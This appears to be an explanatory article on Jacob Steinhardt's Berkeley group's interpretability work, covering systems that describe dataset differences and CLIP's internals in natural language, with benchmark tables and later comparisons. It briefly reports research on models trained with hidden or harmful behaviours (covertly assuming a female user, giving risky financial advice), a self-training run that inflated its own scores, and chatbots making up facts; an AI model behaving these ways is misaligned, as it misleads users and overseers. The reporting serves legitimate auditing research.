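# Jacob Steinhardt's group on describing data and model internals in natural language

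## 2022: finding a sentence that tells two sets of texts apart

Jacob Steinhardt leads a computer science research group at the University of California, Berkeley. Since 2022, the group and people who worked with it have built systems that describe in ordinary sentences how datasets differ and what the parts of a neural network represent. The work belongs to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI systems, and specifically to scalable interpretability, which uses methods that need no more human labour for larger systems, usually because an AI does the reading.

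There is often too much material for people to read, so Steinhardt's group asked whether a language model could read it and report in words. Even a modest comparison, such as how this year's tweets on a subject differ from last year's, can mean reading hundreds of samples before a pattern appears. Steinhardt gives larger examples in *Oversight assistants turning compute into understanding*, a later post on the aims of his work: Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, has about 2.3 million neurons, and a single collection of records from AI agents can run to 400 million words and parts of words.

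*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. It can write text by repeating this prediction. Modern language models are neural networks, which consist of many small computing units called neurons. Each neuron takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights set during training, and outputs one number. Activations are the numbers a network computes internally while processing an input. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, count a neuron as having fired when its activation is positive. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text or image, and similar items have embeddings that are close together.

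Prompting means giving a model text to continue, such as a question or a few worked examples. This changes the model's activations but not its weights. Fine-tuning means training the model further on examples of a particular task, which changes the weights. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, fine-tuning gives strong results on many benchmarks, but prompting needs far less task-specific data.

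The group's first system used both. Ruiqi Zhong, Charlie Snell, Dan Klein and Steinhardt, all at Berkeley, presented it in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (2022). In the blog post *Early 2022 paper round up*, Steinhardt credits Zhong and Snell with building it. He hoped that AI would help people make better decisions by explaining data too complex for them to process, and he saw the system as a working example of this.

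### Scoring a description

Take two sets of texts, D0 and D1. A natural language hypothesis is a short string s, such as "is longer in sentence length", together with a rule h that takes one text from each set and returns 1 or 0. The rule returns 1 when people consider x1, the text from D1, to be "more s" than x0, the text from D0. In practice "people" means a majority of the crowdworkers who look at the pair. The classification accuracy of the hypothesis is the average answer over random pairs:

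CA(h) = E[h(x1, x0)], where x1 is a random text from D1 and x0 a random text from D0.

A score of 1 means the description always points to the right text. A description unrelated to the difference should score about one half. In their conference talk slides, Zhong and colleagues express the same idea without symbols, saying that a good description helps a person tell the two sets apart.

Formally, this is ordinary statistical learning, a search for the hypothesis that scores best, except that the hypotheses are English sentences. There are too many sentences to try them all, and scoring each one is expensive because it depends on human judgments. Checking one description on 100 pairs costs about $10, according to the slides.

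Many questions can be posed as a comparison between two sets of texts. To describe a neuron, one can compare the inputs that activate it (D1) with other inputs (D0); the answer might be "is military-related". Comparing a model's training data with the data it meets in use can show how the two differ. Zhong and colleagues name neurons as an application, but their experiments cover only datasets and clusters of text. A high score would show which inputs activate a neuron, but not what the rest of the network does with its signal.

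### Proposing and verifying

The system uses one model, the proposer, to read a few samples and suggest descriptions, and another, the verifier, to check each description against many more samples. Steinhardt later generalized this approach in *Oversight assistants turning compute into understanding*, arguing that in most AI oversight tasks, discoveries take a lot of work to make but are comparatively easy to check.

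The proposer is GPT-3, which could take in only 2,048 tokens (words or word-parts) at a time. The prompt therefore has room for five texts from each set, followed by the opening "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1", which GPT-3 completes. The sets may overlap, and a text from D1 that looks like D0 would mislead the proposer. The researchers therefore fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large, a smaller language model, to predict which set each text came from, and ranked the texts by how confident its predictions were. They drew ten random selections from each of three pools (the top 5 percent, the top 20 percent, and all texts) and had GPT-3 complete each prompt twice, which gives 3 × 10 × 2 = 60 candidates.

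Without constraints, GPT-3 tends to write completions such as "is more positive, while sentences from group 0 are ungrammatical". This makes two claims, and the second is about a whole group, so no one can check it against a single text. The researchers blocked words like "group" and cut the output off at the first comma or full stop.

The verifier is UnifiedQA, a question-answering model with 11 billion parameters (a parameter is one of the numbers that training sets). It receives a pair of texts, A and B, and a question of the form "Is it true that sentence A is more positive?" Models of this kind may lean towards "yes" whatever the texts contain, so the system asks about each pair in both orders. If V is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the pair's score is

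½ × (V(s, x1, x0) − V(s, x0, x1) + 1).

The pair scores 1 if the verifier picks the D1 text in both orders, 0 if it picks the D0 text in both, and 0.5 if it gives the same answer twice. A verifier that always answered "yes" would therefore give every candidate the same score, 0.5.

Suppose the candidate is "is military-related", D1 holds the texts that trigger some neuron, and the verifier checks four pairs. In two pairs, the triggering text is about a regiment and the other is about cooking, so each pair scores 1. In the third, neither text is military-related, so the verifier answers "no" both times and the pair scores 0.5. In the fourth, the triggering text describes a wedding and the other describes a naval blockade, so the pair scores 0. The estimated accuracy is (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0) / 4 = 0.625, which is better than chance, but the candidate describes the neuron poorly.

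The score is simpler to interpret when the description is a predicate, meaning that it is short and either true or false of a single sample. If the predicate is true of a share p1 of D1 and a share p0 of D0, and the verifier makes no mistakes, the expected accuracy is ½ + ½(p1 − p0), which depends only on the gap between the two shares. For example, a predicate true of 80 percent of D1 and 20 percent of D0 scores 0.8.

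The system estimates each candidate's accuracy from 400 random pairs, ranks the 60 candidates, and keeps the top five. One comparison requires 48,000 questions, so a model has to replace the crowdworkers. With 400 pairs, the standard error can be as large as 0.025, so the ranking of two candidates a percentage point or two apart is unreliable.

The authors also interpreted the scheme probabilistically. The true description h is unknown and has a prior probability p(h), and the set membership Y of each text X is evidence about it. By Bayes' rule, the probability of h given all the texts is proportional to p(h) × ∏ p(Y | X, h). The verifier estimates the factors p(Y | X, h) one text at a time, while the proposer guesses h directly from ten texts. The authors used this interpretation as a guide to future work and did not implement it.

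### Training data from 302 descriptions

Nobody had trained GPT-3 to propose differences or UnifiedQA to check them, and no collection of examples existed. The researchers made one by working backwards from descriptions to texts. They wrote ten descriptions themselves, then repeatedly showed GPT-3 five from the pool and added the new ones it produced, until they had 302. Some are shallow (a sentence ends with the word "yay"), some are topical ("loves school"), and some are political ("supports universal healthcare").

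GPT-3 then wrote texts meant to satisfy each hypothesis. The researchers listed forbidden words by hand, because otherwise a text for "loves school" could be "I love school". Texts for one hypothesis served as counterexamples for the others. This works for "talks about microwaves", which hardly any random text satisfies, but not for broad hypotheses like "uses past tense", so for those the researchers added contrasting hypotheses such as "uses future tense". Three crowdworkers judged each text, and a majority vote decided whether to keep it. Where fewer than five texts remained, the researchers wrote more themselves.

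From this, the proposer learned to produce a hypothesis when shown five texts that satisfy it and five that do not. The verifier learned to answer correctly on 30 pairs of texts per hypothesis.

### The test on 54 tasks

To test the system's descriptions, Zhong and colleagues needed pairs of text sets with a known difference. They used 54 binary classification tasks for which people had already described the positive class, with phrases such as "is about math or science", "is against feminism" and "contains grammar errors". The system saw the two classes of texts but not these descriptions.

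BERTScore, an automatic measure of sentence similarity, ranked the systems in the expected order but barely separated them, with 0.930 for the best and 0.899 for the worst. So the researchers rated all 1,350 outputs by hand, without knowing which system had produced each one. They used four grades: same meaning as a human description, close in meaning, correlated but different in meaning, and unrelated. A system's grade on each task was the best grade among its five descriptions.

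| System | Same meaning | Close | Correlated | Unrelated | Same or close |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 175B proposer, fine-tuned, with verifier | 31 | 10 | 7 | 6 | 41 (76%) |
| 13B proposer, fine-tuned, with verifier | 22 | 11 | 10 | 11 | 33 (61%) |
| 13B proposer, not fine-tuned, with verifier | 11 | 6 | 10 | 27 | 17 (31%) |
| 13B proposer, not fine-tuned, no verifier | 4 | 0 | 6 | 44 | 4 (7%) |
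| Training hypotheses only, with verifier | 5 | 5 | 21 | 23 | 10 (19%) |

("175B" and "13B" stand for 175 billion and 13 billion parameters.)

The headline improvement from 7 to 61 percent combines the effects of two changes. Adding the verifier to an untuned proposer raised the count from 4 tasks to 17, and fine-tuning the proposer raised it to 33. Nobody tested a fine-tuned proposer without a verifier, so how much the verifier still adds after tuning is uncertain. The researchers had the impression that it helped, because the tuned proposer still sometimes repeated a training hypothesis or described one sample at length, and the verifier filtered out such outputs. In the bottom row of the table, a proposer that could only repeat the 302 training hypotheses succeeded on 10 tasks, so the tuned models were not just repeating hypotheses from training.

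Counting the best of five descriptions makes the system's results look a little better. If only the top-ranked description counts, the 175B system's answer is the same as the correct one or close to it in meaning on 32 tasks instead of 41, and the same on 13 instead of 31. Counting the top two raises the 13 to 26, so the right description was often in second place, and it is useful to read the whole list.

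These results come from 2022 models, which were limited most by how little text they could take in at once. Jurafsky and Martin describe current models that take in hundreds of thousands of tokens, so a proposer no longer has to base its candidate sentences on only ten texts.

### What it found in real datasets

The benchmark scores outputs against human descriptions, at least one of which was wrong. SUBJ, which Pang and Lee published in 2004, is a widely used dataset for telling subjective from objective sentences. The system described its "subjective" class as "is a quote from a film review" and its "objective" class as "is a plot summary of a film". The authors checked the 2004 paper and found that Pang and Lee had built the dataset this way, from 5,000 snippets from a film review site and about as many sentences from plot summaries. Several later papers, including one by Zhong and Klein,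 had used SUBJ as a test of subjectivity without noticing this. The benchmark still counts the outputs for both SUBJ classes as "unrelated" because they do not match the human labels, and these are two of the best system's six failures.

The system also found shortcuts, which are patterns that let a model get the right answer for the wrong reason. MNLI is a dataset of sentence pairs labeled by whether one sentence follows from or contradicts the other. For its contradiction class, the system's output included "contains a negative statement". Gururangan and colleagues had already reported this shortcut in 2018, so the result serves as a check against a known answer.

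Given a popular dataset of spam and ordinary text messages, the system reported that spam "has a higher number of hyperlinks". The researchers then took a classifier with 99 percent accuracy on that dataset and gave it ten of their own research messages, each with a link. It marked all ten as spam, but none after the links were removed. Ten messages is a small sample, but unlike the other evidence, this experiment showed that a network trained on the data relied on the feature the system had described.

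The last experiment compared the system with a person. The authors turned 9,992 Wikipedia sentences into embeddings, grouped them into 64 clusters, and picked ten clusters at random. One author, acting as the expert, read 20 sentences from each cluster and wrote a description. The system described the same clusters, with each cluster as D1 and all the others as D0. Based on crowdworkers' judgments, the system's descriptions had an average accuracy of 0.80 and the expert's 0.77. However, the expert had also chosen the best of the system's five descriptions for each cluster, so the 0.80 measures the system with a human selector. With ten clusters and a gap of 0.03, the result is best read as a draw. Even so, the system lets a person choose from five sentences instead of reading 20 samples and writing one.

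### Limits

The verifier was the weaker of the two models. Given the human-written descriptions for the 54 tasks, it separated the classes with accuracy well below 1. The descriptions may explain some of that shortfall, as SUBJ suggests, but larger and fine-tuned verifiers did better, so much of it was due to the model. In the spam case, a simple rule would have detected hyperlinks more reliably than UnifiedQA did, and the paper credits the discovery about hyperlinks to the much larger proposer.

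*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) applies the scheme to texts from two language models, with stricter checking. Its verifier scores one held-out text at a time, without information about which model wrote it, from 0 to 100 on how well it fits a hypothesis about the difference. Statistical tests then determine whether the scores differ between the two models, with a correction for the number of hypotheses. The 2022 ranking has no such correction, so the top hypothesis of 60 will tend to look better than it is because the estimates are noisy.

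A commenter on *Early 2022 paper round up* raised a more basic objection, that "summarizing differences" claimed too much, because a hypothesis can score well by telling which set a text came from and still miss most of the ways the sets differ. Steinhardt replied that he agreed with pretty much all of this. Zhong and colleagues concede that one short sentence is sometimes not enough and suggest joining several with "and". In their method, the ranking also determines which differences matter, whereas a 2023 successor, *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, lets the user state a goal. Relying on one short description is a bigger problem for neurons, because a single neuron often fires on several unrelated kinds of input, as Feldhus and Kopf point out, and no single short phrase then fits.

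Words, unlike numbers, are also open to interpretation. Sap and colleagues found in 2021 that annotators from different social backgrounds disagree about whether a sentence is offensive. The definition of accuracy settles such disagreements by taking a description to mean what most crowdworkers think it means. This makes the score well defined, but dependent on those crowdworkers' interpretation and, once the verifier replaces them, on the interpretation UnifiedQA has learned.

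*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) shows how much trouble this can cause. It examines neuron descriptions written by GPT-4, a later OpenAI model. One of them is "years, mostly from the 1980s and 2000s", which doesn't settle whether the neuron should fire on 1975, so nobody can say whether a failure to fire on 1975 counts against the description. More than 30 percent of the descriptions in that collection contain "related to", which is just as vague. One remedy would be a restricted form of English with fixed meanings, but people would need training to read it, and the paper suggests that a programming language might serve better. But a program would not give Zhong and colleagues what they wanted, a result that anyone can read. A looser remedy within their scheme is to run the vague description through the verifier on many samples and see where it answers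 "yes". The answers fix one reading of the phrase, though not necessarily the one a human reader would have chosen.

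## 2023 to 2024: adding goals, clusters, statistical models and images

The 2022 system ranked descriptions only by how well they told two sets of texts apart, so it ranked the clearest difference first even when the user had no interest in it. For example, a teacher might want to know how the writing style of high-scoring essays differs from that of low-scoring ones. "Achieves higher scores" separates the two groups perfectly but has nothing to do with style. Zhong, Steinhardt and four colleagues give this example in their 2023 paper on D5, a version of the task in which the user also states a goal. D5 is named for the five words beginning with D in the paper's title.

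### D5: validity and relevance

A D5 system receives two collections of texts, corpus A and corpus B, and a goal such as "comparing the side effects of drug A and drug B". It returns predicates that hold more often in corpus A, for example "mentions feelings of paranoia". A good predicate must be valid and relevant.

Validity measures how much more often the predicate holds in A than in B. Let T(h, x) be the certainty, from 0 to 1, that predicate h is true of text x, which the researchers estimate by averaging the answers of three crowdworkers. Then

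V(h) = E[T(h, x)] over texts x from A − E[T(h, x)] over texts x from B.

A predicate that is clearly true of 30 percent of A and 10 percent of B has a validity of 0.2. The 2022 score also depended on the difference between the two proportions.

Relevance is rated 2, 1 or 0. If the goal is about writing style, "write in first person" gets 2, "use the word 'I'" gets 1 because it hints at style, and "argue for abortion" gets 0.

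The system works much like its predecessor. The proposer, a later version of GPT-3, now receives the goal along with the sample texts and generates 60 candidate descriptions. The verifier, an open model called Flan-T5 that the researchers fine-tuned on crowdworkers' judgments, checks the candidates against one text at a time. The system then drops every candidate whose difference between the corpora could plausibly be due to chance (a p-value above 0.001). The system uses only half of each corpus, and the other half is reserved for people to check the results, so a description that fits only the texts it came from should fail there.

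The researchers generated SynD5, a set of 300 problems with known answers, to test whether the goal helps. In each problem the two corpora differ in two ways. If the goal is about topic, corpus A might be mostly about sports and corpus B mostly about art, while every text in A is in English and every text in B is in French. The topic difference is the right answer, and the language difference is a distractor that is at least as clear-cut. Each system gives one predicate, and another language model, Claude, judges whether it means the same as the known answer.

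| Proposer | Goal and verifier | Verifier only | Goal only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 15% | 8% | 5% |
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) | 12% | 2% | 4% | 1% |

The verifier isn't given the goal, so a distractor that gets onto the candidate list is likely to rank first. The goal can help only by keeping distractors off the list, and it does this imperfectly, since even the best version failed on nearly three in four problems.

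The researchers also spent nine months collecting OpenD5, a set of 675 real problems with no known answers. It contains 4.4 million texts, including airline reviews, rap lyrics and language model errors. For 100 of the problems, three of the researchers rated candidate answers from GPT-3 without knowing which prompts had included the goal. They judged 79 percent of the candidates fully relevant when the prompt included the goal, compared with 52 percent when it didn't. The three agreed only moderately on the ratings, but each person's ratings separately showed that including the goal made the candidates more relevant. Ratings by crowdworkers and three other language models showed the same.

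### How far to trust a discovery

The system produced 3,296 discoveries when run on all of OpenD5. Having crowdworkers check them all was too expensive, so the researchers hand-picked 21 that were relevant, needed no expert knowledge to judge and looked likely to pass. The checks cost about $1,500, and 13 discoveries survived a correction for multiple testing. Because the 21 were hand-picked, this result can't be used to estimate how many of the other 3,275 are true.

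The crowdworkers' scores are more informative. One description was that Obama's speeches on immigrants argue for fair and just treatment more often than Trump's. Its validity score was 0.35 from the verifier and 0.16 from the crowdworkers. For "mentions lack of legroom", a description of reviews of Air Canada's low-price subsidiary, the scores were 0.38 and 0.16. The verifier's score was higher for all five discoveries detailed in the paper. Each human estimate used fewer than 200 texts, but the p-values imply a standard error of about 0.04 for the first one, which is too small to explain the gap. The two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 71 percent, so the verifier is better at ranking discoveries than at estimating their validity.

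Zhong and colleagues ran into the same problem in a small training experiment, in which Flan-T5 proposed descriptions for groups of four texts, scored its own proposals, and trained on the highest-scoring ones. Validity rose from 0.22 to 0.37 by the model's own estimate but only from 0.07 to 0.10 according to crowdworkers, so most of the apparent gain came from the model getting better at writing descriptions that it scored highly.

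Even a correct validity score doesn't identify a cause. Suppose passengers complain about legroom in 30 percent of reviews of long flights and 10 percent of reviews of short ones, whichever airline they fly. If long flights make up 80 percent of airline A's reviews and 20 percent of airline B's, the complaint appears in 26 percent of A's reviews and 14 percent of B's. The validity is 0.12 because more of A's reviews are of long flights, even though both airlines have the same legroom.

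In the paper's example, women mention children or family more often than men do when describing happy moments. Family may matter more to the women who wrote the descriptions, or women may mention people of all kinds more often. Crowdworkers who associate women with family may also have read it into the texts. The same caution applies to neural networks, because a predicate can separate the inputs on which a neuron fires from other inputs without being what the neuron responds to. The researchers could draw a stronger conclusion in the 2022 spam experiment because they removed the links and saw the classifier change its answer, a step that D5 does not include.

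### Clusters that come with their descriptions

D5 scores each description separately, so a paraphrase of a good description also scores well. On airline reviews, for example, it produced one predicate about rude and unprofessional staff and another about rude and unhelpful staff. Wang, Shang and Zhong (2023), in *Goal-Driven Explainable Clustering via Language Descriptions*, introduce GoalEx, which sorts a single corpus into groups, gives each group a predicate, and scores the whole set of predicates together. Steinhardt is not an author of this paper. Ruiqi Zhong is its link to the group, and members of the group gave feedback, according to the acknowledgements.

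Ordinary clustering turns texts into embeddings and groups the ones that lie close together. A person then has to work out what each group has in common. GoalEx generates candidate descriptions first. A proposer reads part of the corpus and the user's goal, such as "cluster based on sentiment", and suggests 30 to 50 predicates. A verifier then checks whether each predicate is true of each text. Finally, the method selects the K predicates that come closest to covering each text exactly once.

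The paper illustrates the selection with five texts and four candidates, where 1 means that the predicate is true of the text:

| Text | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Candidate 3 | Candidate 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| d | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| e | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Let m be the number of selected predicates that are true of a text. The text adds 1 to the loss if m = 0, nothing if m = 1, and λ(m − 1) if m > 1, where λ sets the penalty for overlap. Candidates 1, 2 and 3 cover every text exactly once, for a loss of 0. Candidates 1, 2 and 4 miss text d and cover text e twice, so with λ = 0.5 the loss is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5.

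Here one can try all the combinations by hand, but there are over 500 million ways to choose 8 predicates from 50. Wang and colleagues therefore give each text an extra variable a, require a ≥ 1 − m and a ≥ λ(m − 1), and minimize the sum of the a's. This turns the problem into an integer linear program, a standard form that has good solvers.

They tested GoalEx on corpora with known groups and measured its F1 score, which is high only if a cluster contains most of the texts that belong in it and few that don't. When the goal was to group New York Times articles by location, GoalEx scored 76 out of 100 and the best baseline 55. One baseline, Instructor, is an embedding model that accepts instructions, but it still grouped mainly by topic. On plain topic clustering, GoalEx had little or no advantage over embeddings. On one dataset, DBpedia, it scored 71 to Instructor's 82, partly because it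 merged animals and plants into "biology".

GoalEx was much worse at clustering by writing style. It scored 31 on a synthetic corpus where random assignment scores 27, and stronger models (GPT-4 as proposer, GPT-3.5 as verifier) raised this only to 45. The predicates for style were often wrong. For example, the cluster that best matched tweets had the description "instructional or informative".

GoalEx was tested on 12 open-ended problems, such as sorting arguments against spanking or complaints about machine-written summaries. Crowdworkers saw a text with two of GoalEx's descriptions and picked the one for the text's cluster 80 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent when the descriptions were keywords from Instructor's clusters. But GoalEx's eight clusters covered only 66 percent of the texts on average, and 60 percent fell into exactly one cluster. The paper argues that leaving a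 text out can be more honest than forcing it into a group where it doesn't belong. That is reasonable, though a user who wants an overview of a corpus gets no description of about a third of its texts.

### Predicates inside statistical models

*Explaining Datasets in Words* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which Klein and Steinhardt again coauthored, introduced one method for clustering data, tracking how a collection changes over time, and finding which features predict an outcome. The method uses statistical models, which describe data through parameters. For text, these parameters are usually long lists of numbers that readers can't interpret, but in this method some of them are predicates.

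The basic building block is a probability distribution over the texts in the corpus:

p(x | φ, w) ∝ exp(w₁φ₁(x) + … + w_Kφ_K(x)).

Each φ(x) is 1 if the predicate is true of text x and 0 if not, and each w is a weight. For example, if the predicates "is in English" and "is sports-related" have weights −5 and 3, a sports text in French has a probability proportional to exp(3), and an English text on another subject has one proportional to exp(−5). The French text is therefore about 3,000 times as probable.

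Different rules for the weights give different models. In clustering, all of each text's weight is on one predicate, and texts that fit none go in a background cluster. In a time series, the weights change over time, with a penalty for sudden changes. In classification, the 0/1 answers are the inputs to a logistic regression, which learns how strongly each predicate indicates each class. Zhong and colleagues mention that the classification model could be used to explain what activates a neuron. Since it can combine several predicates, it could in principle describe a neuron that fires on unrelated kinds of input.

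Fitting the weights is routine, but the predicates are harder to fit because they are English sentences, which can't be adjusted in small steps. The method therefore temporarily replaces each predicate with a vector, a list of numbers the same length as a text's embedding. The dot product of the vector and the embedding (the sum of the products of their matching entries) stands in for the verifier's yes or no. Gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, can then adjust the vector in small steps until the model fits the data well.

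To turn the vector back into words, the method sorts a sample of texts by their dot product with the vector, shows the sorted list to a language model, and asks what kind of text tends to come later in the list. It runs the verifier on the answers, keeps the five predicates that correlate best with the dot product, and adds the one that gives the best overall fit to the model. It then finds the predicate that contributes least, turns it back into a vector, and repeats the process, ten times in the experiments. Turning a vector into words is similar to describing a neuron, since both require a sentence that describes what makes a number go up.

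On five text collections with known topics, the average F1 scores, now on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

| Method | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Full method | 0.64 |
| GoalEx | 0.62 |
| Without relaxing predicates to vectors | 0.56 |
| Without repeated refinement | 0.53 |
| Plain prompting for predicates | 0.27 |

The full method did better than GoalEx on a collection of congressional bills (0.45 against 0.33) and worse on DBpedia (0.68 against 0.75), so neither is clearly better for clustering alone. Its advantage over GoalEx is that the same procedure also handles other models. On time-series problems it scored 0.64, which fell to 0.47 when the researchers shuffled the order of the texts, confirming that it uses information about time.

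The group applied the method to WildChat, a collection of a million real conversations with ChatGPT. One of the resulting clusters was "requesting graphic design prompts". For the same kind of request, an older topic model, which describes topics by lists of frequent words, had given "ar prompt description detailed". Using the time-series model, the group found that requests for stories and other written content were increasing. They used the classification model to compare users' votes on two chatbots, and found that people preferred Llama-3-70B to Claude-3-Opus on open-ended questions, but not on technical questions or ones containing code. The people who ran the voting site had reached the same conclusion by hand. The group concedes that the method is slow, because the verifier has to check many combinations of text and predicate, and that some of the predicates are redundant.

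### Images and chatbot answers

Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues, including Zhong and Steinhardt, extended the scheme to images in *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (2023). In their system, VisDiff, an image model captions 20 pictures from each set, and GPT-4 proposes differences based on the captions. CLIP, a model that places images and sentences in one shared space, then ranks the proposals by how much closer each sentence lies to the pictures in the first set than to those in the second. Ranking takes little compute because CLIP needs to process each picture only once, however many sentences it checks. Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues also built a benchmark of 187 pairs of image sets with known differences. On the 50 hardest pairs, such as men wearing Rolex watches against men wearing Omega watches, the top description scored 61 percent and the best of the top five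 scored 80 percent, with half credit for partial matches. They also used VisDiff to compare ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, with ImageNetV2, a later attempt to replicate it. Models are less accurate on ImageNetV2, and VisDiff's top description of it was "photos taken from Instagram". Some of the newer photographs date from 2012 to 2014, when Instagram was growing fast. Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues conjecture that this explains part of the drop in accuracy, but they did not test it.

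In *VibeCheck* (2024), Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, again including Steinhardt, compared two chatbots' answers to the same prompts. A proposer suggests contrasts such as "formal" against "friendly", two language models judge each pair of answers in both orders, and the system looks for new contrasts in the pairs it still gets wrong. The resulting traits predicted which chatbot had written an answer with 80 percent accuracy and which answer users preferred with 61 percent, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. The output included most of the points in a list compiled by 200 human annotators, but omitted that ChatGPT may make up facts. A reader can't detect that from tone or format, and the researchers attributed the omission to a weakness of the proposer.

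### Tests against newer methods

The strongest competition comes from sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn to rebuild an input, such as a text's embedding, from a small number of active features. Each feature tends to correspond to one recognizable concept. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) train a sparse autoencoder on a corpus, use ordinary statistics to pick the few features that best predict an outcome, and then ask a language model to describe only those features.

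They also prove a bound on the error from replacing a feature Z with its description in words, Ẑ. Let S be the difference in the average outcome (on a scale from 0 to 1) between texts with a feature and texts without it. Then |S(Ẑ) − S(Z)| ≤ δ, where δ is small only when the feature is usually active if the description is true (high precision) and the description is usually true if the feature is active (high recall). For a rare feature with S = 0.4 and a description with 90 percent precision and recall, δ is a little over 0.1, so S for the description can't be much below 0.3. The bound concerns prediction, so the warning about causes still applies.

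Movva and colleagues compared their sparse autoencoder method with the 2024 method on news headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in Congress. Of the 60 hypotheses from each method, 45 of theirs and 24 of the older method's held up on new data. Their method processed 114,000 speeches in 18 minutes for $1.29, while the older method took 15 hours and cost $69.92 for only 20,000. The older method is slower and more expensive because its verifier checks every text against every candidate hypothesis, whereas a sparse autoencoder computes all its features for a text in one pass.

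The new method also recovered known topics better, with F1 scores of 0.47 to 0.67 against 0.15 to 0.32. In that test, each method learned only whether a text belonged to any of the target topics. This task differs from the clustering task on which the 2024 method had matched GoalEx. BERTopic, a simple topic model with labels from a language model, scored nearly as well as the new method, at 0.40 to 0.65, and its run on the speeches in Congress cost 19 cents.

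A corpus-wide comparison can still mislead, as in the long-flights example. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) changes the selection step to account for background variables the researcher names, such as flight length. This helps only with variables that someone has thought of and recorded.

The evidence is more mixed for comparing datasets. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), including Dunlap, found larger differences between chatbots with sparse autoencoders than with language-model methods based on Dunlap's earlier work, which cost two to eight times as much. But in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) improved the language-model method and found the two about equally accurate, though they gave different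 kinds of description. For two versions of Google's Gemini, the language-model method produced the description that one "uses tables to present organized and structured information", while the sparse autoencoder detected more pipe and hyphen characters, which form such tables.

Kempf and colleagues also criticize scores that, like validity, combine how often a behavior occurs with how reliably it identifies its source. One model in their tests had learned to give risky financial advice. The description "provides advice that is unethical, dangerous, or harmful" applied to only 3.4 percent of the pairs of answers, but it always identified the right model when it applied. A trait that appeared in every pair but identified the right model 51.7 percent of the time would get the same combined score, although the harmful advice matters far more. They therefore report frequency and reliability separately.

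*Agentic Clustering* (Löwe and Silcock, 2026) still proposes descriptions and then assigns texts to them, but it lets a language model choose what to do in between, such as merging two clusters or testing the current set on unseen texts. It normally continues until more than 85 percent of the test texts fit a cluster. On seven benchmarks, it beat the best earlier method tested by an average of 47 percent on a measure of agreement with the known groups. The comparison did not include GoalEx.

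No method of this kind could have avoided one failure in the tests by Kempf and colleagues. They tested a model trained to assume, without saying so, that its user was a woman. Neither the language model nor the sparse autoencoder found this, and both instead reported side effects of the training, such as shorter answers. The assumption almost never showed in the model's answers to the test prompts, so there was nothing in the texts to describe. Kempf and colleagues suggest that access to the model's internals might have revealed it.

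## 2023 to 2025: labelling the parts of an image model with text

The methods described so far examine only a model's inputs or outputs. In October 2023, the group turned to model internals. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) split the image side of CLIP into parts and labeled them with sentences in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*. The paper appeared at a conference in 2024.

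A language model plays a smaller role here than in the earlier systems. ChatGPT wrote 3,498 candidate sentences, such as "A semicircular arch" and "Photo taken in Seoul, South Korea", without seeing any images or activations. CLIP itself does the matching, as it did when ranking descriptions in VisDiff.

### How CLIP builds an image's embedding

CLIP has a text network and an image network that output embeddings in the same space. Training on captioned images moves each image's embedding toward that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. To classify a photo, one embeds a sentence such as "An image of a Chihuahua" for each possible class and picks the class whose sentence embedding is closest to the photo's. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no training examples of the classes.

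Gandelsman and colleagues studied a version whose image network is a vision transformer. It cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, called a token. It also adds a class token, which doesn't correspond to any patch and eventually holds the result. The tokens then pass through a stack of layers (24 in ViT-L, the model used for most of the results). Each layer has an attention block and an MLP. The attention block contains several heads (16 in ViT-L), which move information between tokens. The MLP contains the neurons and processes each token separately.

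No layer overwrites a token. Each layer adds its output to what is already there, so a token is a running sum of its starting value and everything the layers have added. CLIP multiplies the final class token by a fixed matrix P to get the image's embedding. Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term and then adding, so

embedding = P × (starting value) + Σ P × (attention output) + Σ P × (MLP output),

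where both sums run over the layers. The attention terms can be split further. For the class token, a head gives each token zᵢ a weight αᵢ, multiplies the token by the head's own matrix W, and adds up the results. The weights sum to 1. Token i therefore contributes

cᵢ = P αᵢ W zᵢ

through that head. Adding these contributions over the tokens gives one vector per head, and adding them over heads and layers gives one vector per patch.

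All these vectors lie in the same space as the sentence embeddings. The dot product of the image embedding with the embedding of "An image of a dog" is the sum of the dot products of its terms, so the contribution of each head and each patch to the score can be calculated. CLIP also rescales the class token before applying P. The researchers compute this scaling for each image and include it in the terms, so the sum remains exact.

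A component's direct effect is what it adds to this sum. The decomposition leaves out any indirect effects the component has by changing what later layers compute.

### Which terms matter

ViT-L has 384 attention heads, so the researchers first looked for parts they could ignore. They replaced a component's contribution with its average over many images (mean-ablation) and measured how far zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell. Averaging out the direct effects of all the MLPs lowered ViT-L's accuracy only from 75.25 to 74.12 percent, and two other sizes of the model lost two to three points. Averaging out the early attention layers also changed accuracy little, but averaging out the last four reduced it drastically.

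This justified concentrating on the 64 heads in ViT-L's last four layers. The MLPs and early layers can still be important, because they helped to build the tokens that the late heads work on.

### TextSpan

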